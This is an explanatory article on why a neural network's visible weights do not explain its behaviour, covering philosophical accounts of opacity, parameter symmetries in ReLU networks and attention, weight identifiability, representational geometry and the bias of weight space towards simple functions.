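# Why the weights of a neural network do not explain its behaviour, and how this motivates interpretability research

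## In what sense is a network a black box if its weights are visible?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, carries out a long sequence of simple operations on them and returns other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network's designers choose its architecture, which is the fixed pattern of operations that use the weights, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. Large language models, the networks that power chatbots, have billions or trillions of weights.

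Neural networks are often called black boxes, a term engineers use for a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. The term does not literally fit a network whose weights can all be read. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers can read every parameter, record how each internal component responds to a prompt, and still have neither an explanation of the network's behaviour nor a good way to predict its response to a new prompt.

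### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a bias (a number that also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same.

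Two neurons are enough for a useful example. Leave out the biases, give both neurons the same input x and add their activations:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 this becomes f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 3 the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. At x = −3 they are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. The network computes the absolute value of x.

Training finds such weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, L is the loss and η is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose the weights are now w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, and the next example has input x = −2 and desired output 2. The activations are 0 and 1, so the output is 1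 and the squared error is 1. The derivative of the error with respect to w₂ is 2 × (1 − 2) × (−2) = 4. The derivative with respect to w₁ is 0, because the first neuron is off at this input and a slight change in w₁ would not switch it on. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₂ moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and the output rises from 1 to 1.4.

Language models are trained the same way on a far larger scale. They start with random weights and predict the next word in a snippet of text trillions of times, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

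### The map from weights to functions

Training changes weights, but its users care about the function that comes out. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave a formal definition of the link between the two. Let p be the number of weights, Θ ⊆ ℝᵖ the set of values they can take, and F the set of functions from inputs to outputs that the architecture can express. The parameter-to-function map is then

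M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

where f_θ is the function that the network computes when its weights are θ. The map matters because gradient descent searches in Θ, while properties such as accuracy on new data belong to f_θ.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that F can cover all possible inputs or only those in some data set. The choice matters because two settings of the weights may label every image in a test set identically, and so count as one function on that set, but label images outside it differently.

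For the two-neuron network, θ is the pair (w₁, w₂). Here is what M does to four such pairs:

| w₁ | w₂ | Function | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = \|x\| | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | 2·ReLU(−x) | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2·ReLU(x) | 6 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | \|x\| | 3 | 3 |

Start with the absolute value and flip the sign of w₁. The function becomes 2·ReLU(−x), which differs from |x| at every input except zero. Outputs for positive inputs vanish, and outputs for negative inputs double, although the first neuron had contributed nothing there before the flip. The flip subtracts x from the output whatever the other weight is, but the function that results depends on both weights: with w₂ = 1, the same change of w₁ from 1 to −1 turns 2·ReLU(x) into |x|. So a person who knows only that w₁ equals 1 can tell that the first neuron adds ReLU(x) to the output,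 but not which function the network computes. (Two rows of the table give the same function, a small instance of a symmetry.)

A linear regression fits a straight line y = a + bx to data. The slope b is how much the prediction changes when x rises by one unit, whatever the values of x and a. In the two-neuron network, by contrast, the slope at a given x is the sum of the weights of the neurons that are on at that x, and which neurons are on depends on both the weights and x.

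Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that even the weights of a linear model can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The weight on vaccination still describes exactly how the model's prediction changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed, but whether it also describes anything about vaccines depends on which other inputs the model includes.

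Commented source code is readable because a programmer recorded the purpose of each line in comments and variable names. Weights have no such record, and a compiled program has lost most of it. People can still misunderstand what readable code does. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that users of the packages had not known about.

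### The easy direction and the hard ones

A computer can calculate f_θ(x) for one x in a moment, using a fixed amount of arithmetic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) stresses that people who study networks have access that is unusual among the sciences: they can measure every internal quantity exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part of the system at any point. The paper compares them to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces and can move each atom at will.

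Describing what f_θ does over all inputs is much harder. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a single yes-or-no output. If every neuron has a bias, the network has 2,001 weights. There are only 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so one can run them all and write out the whole function as a table. Someone would still have to notice a rule in the table, for instance that the output is 1 whenever most of the inputs are 1. A complete table is also feasible only for tiny networks. Even a pure black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels allows 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible inputs.

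A test therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the network may behave unexpectedly on the rest. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with their texts. Researchers found that when they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this error, but that it became easy to explain once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

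The other hard task is to work backwards from a desired function to weights that would produce it. Gradient descent does part of this by finding weights that give the desired outputs on the training examples. But those examples don't determine what happens on other inputs, and gradient descent doesn't explain why the weights work. In the two-neuron network, a person can see that changing w₂ from −1 to −2 doubles the output for negative inputs and leaves it alone for positive ones. The edit is obvious because the whole function fits on one line, and nobody has a formula like that for a language model.

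### Three things that people call a black box

Sometimes "black box" means that the weights are secret. A company may let customers send inputs and receive outputs without releasing the weights. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: intentional secrecy, technical illiteracy (the reader's lack of skill), and opacity that arises from the character and scale of machine learning itself. Publishing the weights and teaching people technical skills would address the first two, but would not help an expert who can see the weights and cannot say what they mean, which is the problem Creel addresses.

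Another complaint is that the designers never specified the outcome of training. This can happen even in the two-neuron network, where nothing is hidden. Suppose the designers want |x|, supply correct examples on both sides of zero, and train with small steps. With the same architecture, data and loss, the result still depends on the starting weights. If training starts from w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = −0.5, the weights approach 1 and −1, and the network learns the absolute value. If it starts from w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = 0.5, both neurons are off for every negative input, so the gradient on those examples is zero and they never change the weights. The examples with positive inputs reduce the sum w₁ + w₂ to 1, and training ends near w₁ = 0.7, w₂ = 0.3, which computes ReLU(x) and is wrong for every negative number.

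Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe larger networks with the phrase "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Kästner and Crook similarly distinguish the architecture, which programmers specify before training, from the learned structure that emerges during training, which is what people want explained.

These complaints can occur separately. A lender could keep a five-term credit formula secret even though any clerk would understand it. The failed absolute-value network does not do what its designers intended, but anyone can read what it does from two numbers. A large language model with published weights is not secret, but its weights are still unintelligible and nobody specified the outcome of its training.

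### Philosophical accounts of opacity

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem in computer simulation before neural networks became common. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent ever to know them all. On this account, whether a process is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and when. The two-neuron network is opaque to someone who has not yet worked through it, but not afterwards.

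Whether a language model is essentially opaque to humans depends on which elements of its processing count as relevant, and Humphreys lets this vary with the kind of process. If each multiplication counts, the model is clearly opaque. A model that uses a billion weights to produce one word performs about a billion multiplications, which would take a person about 32 years at one per second. Kästner and Crook adopt Humphreys's definition but count as relevant any robust patterns that sustain the system's behaviour and bear on what a given person wants to know about it. On their reading, a researcher might remove much of the opacity by discovering such patterns, without checking the arithmetic.

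Lipton describes a stricter test, simulatability, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is one of several things he finds people mean by "interpretable". He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the vagueness matters little. The two-neuron network passes this test, but a language model fails it. A linear model with enough inputs also fails, which is one reason Lipton denies that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

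Creel argues, against both Humphreys and Lipton, that being able to follow a program's steps is the wrong test of transparency. Any program's path can be traced in principle, but tracing one input to its output may reveal little about the rest of the program. A program that stops at once with an error message has one very simple path, and that doesn't make it transparent. The objection also applies to the small network. A trace at x = 3 shows one neuron on, the other off and an output of 3, just as it would if the network computed ReLU(x). Creel acknowledges that Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to trace every path, but she replies that the person would need to understand the program's structure to know that they had covered them all.

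The criticism is less secure against Humphreys. Creel reads his 2009 definition as equivalent to an earlier one about breaking a process into acceptable steps, but Humphreys also quotes an example that supports her side. In it, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, but we still wouldn't know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. A complete log of a language model's activations presents the same difficulty.

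Creel proposes three forms of transparency instead of a single test, and she holds that a person can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. For the small network, this means knowing that it computes the absolute value. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. In the small network, one neuron passes on positive inputs, the other reverses the sign of negative ones, and the network adds the two results. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual data and hardware. Creel's example is a cosmic ray that flips bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope. If a ray flipped the bit that stores the sign of w₁, the machine would compute 2·ReLU(−x), and nobody could find the fault by studying the algorithm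 or the code as written.

By Creel's scheme, a large network is only partly transparent. Developers can record a run in full detail, and they know the learning algorithm because they wrote it, but they don't know the algorithm that training produced. Creel observes that one could trace an image through thousands of neurons, and so predict its classification, without learning why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed. A map of components helps with ordinary software, but it is of little use when the components are tiny, simple and very numerous.

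Besides simulatability, Lipton names two other kinds of transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and it is algorithmically transparent if we understand its training procedure, for example through a proof that training converges to a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear regression but not for the two-neuron network, as its two starting points showed, even though that network is easy to simulate and take apart. The network is therefore opaque by Lipton's standard of algorithmic transparency, while in Creel's terms it is transparent in every respect except the learning process. A language model fails all three of Lipton's tests.

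Lipton also recognises explanations given after the fact, which do not describe the mechanism. A model may produce a verbal justification, or a researcher may compute a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output would react to a small change in each part of the input. Both are available for language models, but Lipton cautions that they can mislead. A verbal explanation may be plausible without being faithful to the computation. A saliency map describes the model's behaviour only near one input. For the absolute-value network, the saliency is +1 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −3, and the function cannot be determined from either value alone.

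Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with them. Humphreys's definition uses the second sense. Creel's forms of transparency are also kinds of knowledge, but she sorts them by parts of the system and considers only skilled users, so her account sets aside the user's abilities. What counts as progress can depend on which approach is used. Humphreys says that if better mathematics produced a short formula for a simulation, the opacity would disappear, though the program would be unchanged.

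Humphreys and Creel also disagree about what to do. In earlier work, which Creel quotes, Humphreys advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it, and to improve their models by trial and error while treating the inner connections as a black box. Creel considers this premature because scientists need some access to the mechanism to explain results and catch faults, and partial transparency is often enough for a given purpose.

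Lipton argues that if trust in a model means only confidence that it will perform well, then proven accuracy is sufficient and interpretation adds nothing. He thinks interpretation is needed when the test score leaves out something that matters in use. His example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have lost the care that had kept their death rate low.

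## How many settings of the weights compute the same function?

For almost every architecture in use, infinitely many settings of the weights compute any given function. Many of these settings differ only by a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. For example, swapping the neurons turns one of the two rows for |x| in the earlier table into the other.

### Swapping and rescaling neurons

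To show another symmetry, the two-neuron network needs output weights a₁ and a₂, which multiply the activations before the network adds them:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the function is |x|, as before. Swapping the neurons along with their output weights only reorders the sum. Doubling w₁ and halving a₁ also leaves the function unchanged. At x = 3, the first neuron's activation rises from 3 to 6, but its contribution to the output is still ½ × 6 = 3. At negative x, it contributes 0 before and after the change. The same holds for multiplying w₁ and dividing a₁ by any positive c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). It doesn't hold for negative factors, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

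This network is small enough that we can list every setting of the weights that computes |x|. The slope must be 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, and each neuron is active on only one side of zero. So one neuron has a positive input weight with aw = 1, and the other has a negative input weight with aw = −1. The solutions form two separate two-dimensional surfaces in the four-dimensional space of weights, one for each order of the neurons. We can get from any solution to any other by swapping the neurons and rescaling their weights.

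A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, which for 1,000 neurons is about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷. Each further hidden layer multiplies the count by the factorial of its width, and rescaling adds one free direction per ReLU neuron. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of other activation functions. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's input and output weights together leaves the network's function unchanged, but rescaling them does not. A layer of n tanh neurons therefore has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings, which is huge but finite.

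### Symmetries of attention

Language models mostly use the transformer architecture, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text. At each position the network holds a row of d numbers, x. An attention head, one of several that work side by side in a layer, multiplies x by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query and by another, W_K, to get a key. Queries and keys are shorter rows of d_h numbers. The score that decides how much position m draws from position n is the inner product of m's query and n's key:

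score(m, n) = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The two matrices affect the scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Take any invertible d_h × d_h matrix g, and replace W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ. The product is then

(W_Q g⁻¹)(W_K gᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so every score stays the same. Since g has d_h² entries, there are d_h² free directions, or 16,384 for a head with d_h = 128. The head also has a value matrix, which computes the content it passes on, and an output matrix, which writes that content back. No nonlinear function stands between these two, so they have another d_h² free directions. With d = 4,096, the total is 32,768 free directions among the head's 2,097,152 weights, or 1.6%.

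The share is small because the heads are narrow. In the usual design, where h heads divide the d numbers equally, it is 1/(2h), so half of the weights in a single full-width head would be redundant. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) similarly argues that splitting attention into heads removes redundancy, and estimates that about 90% of the parameters in some multi-head networks are meaningful.

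Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, shrinks the symmetry further. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The score becomes

x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

where the rotation R depends on the distance between m and n. Now R separates g⁻¹ from g, and they cancel only if g commutes with every such rotation. In a plane, the maps that do so are those that rotate and stretch all directions equally, and two numbers describe each of them. With d_h/2 pairs, the query and key matrices are left with d_h free directions: 128 instead of 16,384. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove this, and show that the older sinusoidal encoding, which simply adds a position signal to x, leaves the symmetry intact. The value and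 output matrices keep their full freedom under both encodings. Models in which several heads share one set of keys and values have less, because, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out, all the heads in a group must share the same value–output rotation.

Another symmetry runs through the whole network. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to the same row x, called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how one can rotate x and compensate in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. If the network only multiplied by matrices, any invertible map would do, which would give d² free directions. But transformers also normalise x, for example with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation preserves that size and an uneven stretch does not. Normalisation therefore cuts the freedom from 16.8 million directions to about 8.4 million when d = 4,096.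 (If the normalisation has a learned scale for each entry, one must first fold it into the next matrix.)

Normalisation can also create a symmetry. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, adjusts each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number therefore leaves the network's output the same, even without a compensating change elsewhere.

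### Does the function determine the weights otherwise?

The symmetries above show that different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Those settings might still differ only by these symmetries. Weights are identifiable up to a set of symmetries if any two settings that compute the same function differ only by symmetries in that set.

Zhao and colleagues report that, by theorems of Sussmann (1992) and of Fefferman and Markel (1993), two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. The theorems hold only under certain conditions. Sussmann's applies to minimal networks, for which no smaller network computes the same function. Without some such condition the weights would not be unique, because a neuron with an output weight of zero can have any input weights.

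ReLU networks are harder. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) challenged the common belief that nobody could recover a deep network's weights from its outputs. The method uses the kinks between the linear pieces of a ReLU network's function, which occur where neurons switch on or off. For example, if a network with biases computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), someone using only queries finds a slope of 0 up to x = 0, then 1 up to x = 1, then 2. The two kinks indicate two neurons. Each kink's position gives the ratio of a neuron's bias to its input weight, and the change in slope gives the product of its input and output weights. The flat stretch on the left shows that both neurons switch on as x increases.

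With several inputs, each first-layer neuron produces a kink along a flat boundary. The boundary of a deeper neuron bends where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The bends show which neuron is deeper, and their sharpness gives the weight between neurons in successive layers. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under two assumptions, the boundaries determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to permutation and scaling. The first assumption is that neighbouring regions with different sets of active neurons have different linear formulas, which can fail if a whole layer switches off. The second is that the boundaries of every pair of connected neurons cross somewhere.

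Even then, the theorem has exceptions, but a randomly chosen set of weights has zero probability of being one. Networks that violate the theorem's assumptions are less rare. Rolnick and Körding also found that extra symmetries occur with positive probability. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Tran and colleagues show that, in a single multi-head attention layer, any two settings of the weights that compute the same function are related by reordering heads and applying invertible maps. This holds if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which is true of almost all settings. But a language model stacks many such layers, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes the identifiability of deep networks with nonlinear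 attention as an open problem.

### Redundancy varies across weight space

The amount of redundancy can differ between two weight settings of the same architecture. When all the weights of the four-weight network equal 1, it computes 2·ReLU(x). Small changes to these weights keep both neurons off for negative x, so they can alter only the slope for positive x, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Only one of the four directions in weight space therefore affects the function. Near a setting that computes |x|, two directions do, one for each slope. At 2·ReLU(x), rescaling explains two of the three redundant directions. The third changes how much each neuron contributes to the slope, for example from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5, while the total stays the same.

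Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU Neural Networks*, call the number of directions that matter the functional dimension. More exactly, it is the number of independent ways in which the function changes under infinitesimally small changes of the weights. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden neurons, biases, and a final ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g)

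The network has seven weights. If d is negative and the other six are positive, five numbers describe the function: the positions of two kinks, two slopes and the constant height on the left. The functional dimension is therefore 5, and two of the seven directions are redundant. If instead c and f are positive and the other five are negative, the first hidden neuron only lowers a sum that the final ReLU already sets to zero. The function is then zero up to one kink and rises in a straight line after it. The kink's position and the slope fully describe this function, so five directions are redundant.

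Because of this unevenness, no single count of symmetries describes all the equivalent settings of a ReLU network. Grigsby and colleagues give examples where the settings that compute one function form disconnected pieces, where functional dimension varies among those settings, and where no symmetry of the whole weight space connects two equivalent settings.

They also define a version for a finite set of inputs. On those inputs, the number of directions that matter cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. A single-output network with a million weights thus has at most a thousand directions that affect, to first order, its outputs on a thousand training examples. (Settings that agree only approximately, a kind of redundancy that a quantity called the learning coefficient helps to measure, are a further matter.)

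### One function, many internal geometries

Changes to the weights that preserve a network's function can still change its activations. This matters because researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by the geometry of their internal activity. They show both systems the same inputs. For each system, they then tabulate the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives a representational similarity matrix.

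In the absolute-value network, the activations are (3, 0) at x = 3 and (0, 3) at x = −3. Their inner product is zero, as if the inputs had nothing in common. Adding a third neuron that computes ReLU(x + 10) and has an output weight of zero leaves the network computing |x|, but the activations become (3, 0, 13) and (0, 3, 7). Their inner product is now 91, and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to about 0.9.

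*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out which weights compute the same function in networks with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ and W₁ with QW₁ leaves the function unchanged, but the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. For a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy, the paper gives an exact solution in which the items' hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the hierarchy.

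Braun and colleagues found that, among solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the similarity matrix is unique and reflects the structure of the task. The same holds for solutions that minimise the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights. Individual activations can still differ by a rotation or reflection. Robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such solutions, but good generalisation and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Their simulations suggested that these principles also hold in nonlinear networks.

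*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Its main example is XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Starting from random weights, gradient descent found six distinct two-neuron ReLU solutions, which fall into two families. Both families give the right answers on the task, but they compute different functions on other inputs. As an illustration of how this can happen, |x₁ − x₂| and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) are both correct on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but at x₁ = x₂ = ½ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

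The similarity matrices of solutions from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then took a solution from one family, added a neuron with an output weight of zero, duplicated that neuron and scaled up both copies. This left the function unchanged but moved the similarity matrix towards that of the opposite family. Two networks' similarity matrices can therefore be nearly uncorrelated when the networks compute the same function, and highly correlated when they compute different ones.

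Their general result is that the symmetries they catalogue change hidden activations in only three ways, each of which is reversible. A feature here means one neuron's activations across the chosen inputs. Addition introduces a new feature. Duplication repeats an existing feature, and the copies split the original output weight between them. Scaling multiplies a feature by a number and adjusts the output weight to compensate. Added neurons can have nonzero output weights if their contributions cancel. Removing only one neuron from a cancelling pair would make that neuron look important.

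The similarity matrix then splits into two sums. If H is the table of activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input,

HᵀH = Σ γ_ℓ f_ℓ f_ℓᵀ + Σ γ_k u_k u_kᵀ

where the f's are essential features, which the function depends on, and the u's are auxiliary ones, which contribute nothing that the function requires. In ReLU networks, scaling can give the coefficients γ any positive values. Wider networks have room for more auxiliary features, and the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference geometry grows with width until it reaches a limit. The limit does not depend on the function at all. When the test inputs are affinely independent, as is typical of a few high-dimensional images, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to +1 or −1 for any reference. For 100 such images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

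As in the linear case, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares makes the geometry unique, although the weights themselves can still vary. In the absolute-value network, if one neuron produces ReLU(x) with input weight s, its output weight is 1/s, and s² + 1/s² is smallest at s = 1. An auxiliary neuron would only add to the sum, so the minimum excludes it. Splitting the neuron into two copies, each with input and output weights of 1/√2, is still possible because it changes neither the sum of squares nor the similarity matrix.

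Theiss and colleagues prove that this holds in general for ReLU if the network is wide enough for a suitable minimum to exist and the essential features' contributions, as represented by their input and output weights, are linearly independent. Each essential feature then appears in the similarity matrix with a weight equal to its contribution to the function. All six XOR solutions satisfy both conditions.

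It is uncertain how far this helps with real networks. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but is not guaranteed to reach an exact minimum. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue contains every equivalent setting.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under nondegeneracy assumptions, two deeper models with the same behaviour have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). A linear readout can therefore recover the same information from either model's final layer, although the angles and lengths of the activations may differ. The assumptions have to exclude neurons that don't affect the output, since their activations could be anything.

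### Does non-uniqueness make a network opaque?

If a symmetry changes some quantity but leaves the function alone, that quantity by itself cannot explain the function. For example, a neuron's importance in a ReLU network cannot be judged from an input weight of 1,000, because the output weight may be a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Symmetries therefore rule out some ways of reading the weights, but not necessarily all of them.

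Researchers sometimes rely on such quantities. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in language models by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. The attention symmetry changes these cosines, even with rotary encoding, but not the model's scores. KeyDiff could therefore discard different pieces of text under two settings that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well, but they object to using the geometry of the keys to explain what the model computes.

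They accept the reply that training returns one particular setting of the weights, and that the geometry of this setting is a fact about the trained network. But they say that a researcher who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

Non-uniqueness alone is a weak reason to call a network's weights unintelligible. The fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are equal, but that does not make fractions hard to understand. We can reduce them to lowest terms, and we can treat a network's known symmetries similarly. In the absolute-value network, the product aw does not change under rescaling and gives the slope directly. In an attention head, we can study W_Q W_Kᵀ instead of the separate matrices.

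Another approach is to bring networks into a common form before comparing them. Averaging the input weights (1, −1) with the swapped version (−1, 1) gives (0, 0), which makes the network always output zero. If one network is swapped to match the other first, the average is a working network. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models by computing the rotation that best matches one model's query and key matrices to another's. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which removing permutation and scaling symmetries made it easier to move in a straight line between trained networks without increasing the loss.

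However, factoring out symmetries barely reduces the amount there is to read. In a model with seven billion weights, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, with the sizes used above and rotary encoding, the attention heads have about 17 million free directions and the residual stream about 8 million. Together these are less than half of one per cent of the number of weights. Permutations remove no directions, so nearly seven billion unlabelled numbers would remain after eliminating all of these symmetries.

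Networks built to have no exact symmetry are no easier to read for that reason. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study designs that fix some weights at random values before training, so that no two neurons are interchangeable. They found that such networks can still have large families of solutions that are approximately equivalent on the data. A neuron that cannot see one pixel, for instance, may infer its brightness from neighbouring pixels and do the same job as a neuron that can. But even if exactly one setting computed a given function, its uniqueness would not tell anyone what the numbers do. (Whether one fixed network can have several good explanations is a separate question.)

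Likewise, if Rolnick and Körding's recovery method worked perfectly on a language model with secret weights, it would end the secrecy, but the weights would still be as hard to understand as published ones.

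## Which functions occupy most of weight space?

Some functions take up far more of weight space than others. Suppose the two weights in f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) are random and independent, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Both weights are positive a quarter of the time, and the output is then positive only for positive x. Both are negative another quarter of the time, and the output is then positive only for negative x. The signs differ the other half of the time, and the output is then positive on both sides of zero, as it is for |x|. This third pattern therefore takes up half of weight space, twice as much as either of the others.

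Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. P(f) measures the volume of weight space that f occupies, and it depends on the architecture and on the distribution the weights are drawn from. In larger networks, this volume varies by many orders of magnitude from one function to another.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) in their small network with seven binary inputs. Each of its functions is a string of 128 output bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In samples of ten million to ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again. Ranked by frequency, they closely followed Zipf's law:

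P(r) = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r)

where r is the function's rank. By this formula the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. However, ten billion draws cannot reveal probabilities far below one in ten billion. The figure of 39 orders of magnitude assumes that the law also holds for functions that nobody has drawn.

The high-probability functions were all simple by the main measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that compress well. A string of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a typical random string barely compresses. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, sampled the same kind of network 100 million times and found that the most probable functions gave the same answer to every input.

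A result from algorithmic information theory suggests why probability and simplicity go together:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on P(f) by the same factor. The bound applies if the map from weights to functions has a short description, as a network's architecture does. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that this argument shows only that any bias must obey the bound, not that a map is biased. They therefore needed the experiments to show bias, and they extended them to a four-layer image network labelling 1,000 photographs. The more probable labellings were simpler there too.

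They proposed that this bias explains why large networks work on new data. A network with more weights than training examples could fit every example and still be wrong on all other inputs. But if most weight settings that fit the examples compute simple functions, and real tasks are also fairly simple, a network that fits the examples should be expected to perform well on new data.

Weights can be hard to read even when the function they compute is simple. A randomly drawn network that always outputs 0 still has 2,001 weights, and no single weight shows that the output is constant.

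### Does training find functions in proportion to their volume?

Developers train networks instead of drawing random weights until some fit the data, so the volumes matter in practice only if training finds functions with larger volumes more often. Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison on their Boolean network and found that how often training reached a function agreed closely with its volume, with some scatter. They used variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples, because plain SGD failed to fit the data.

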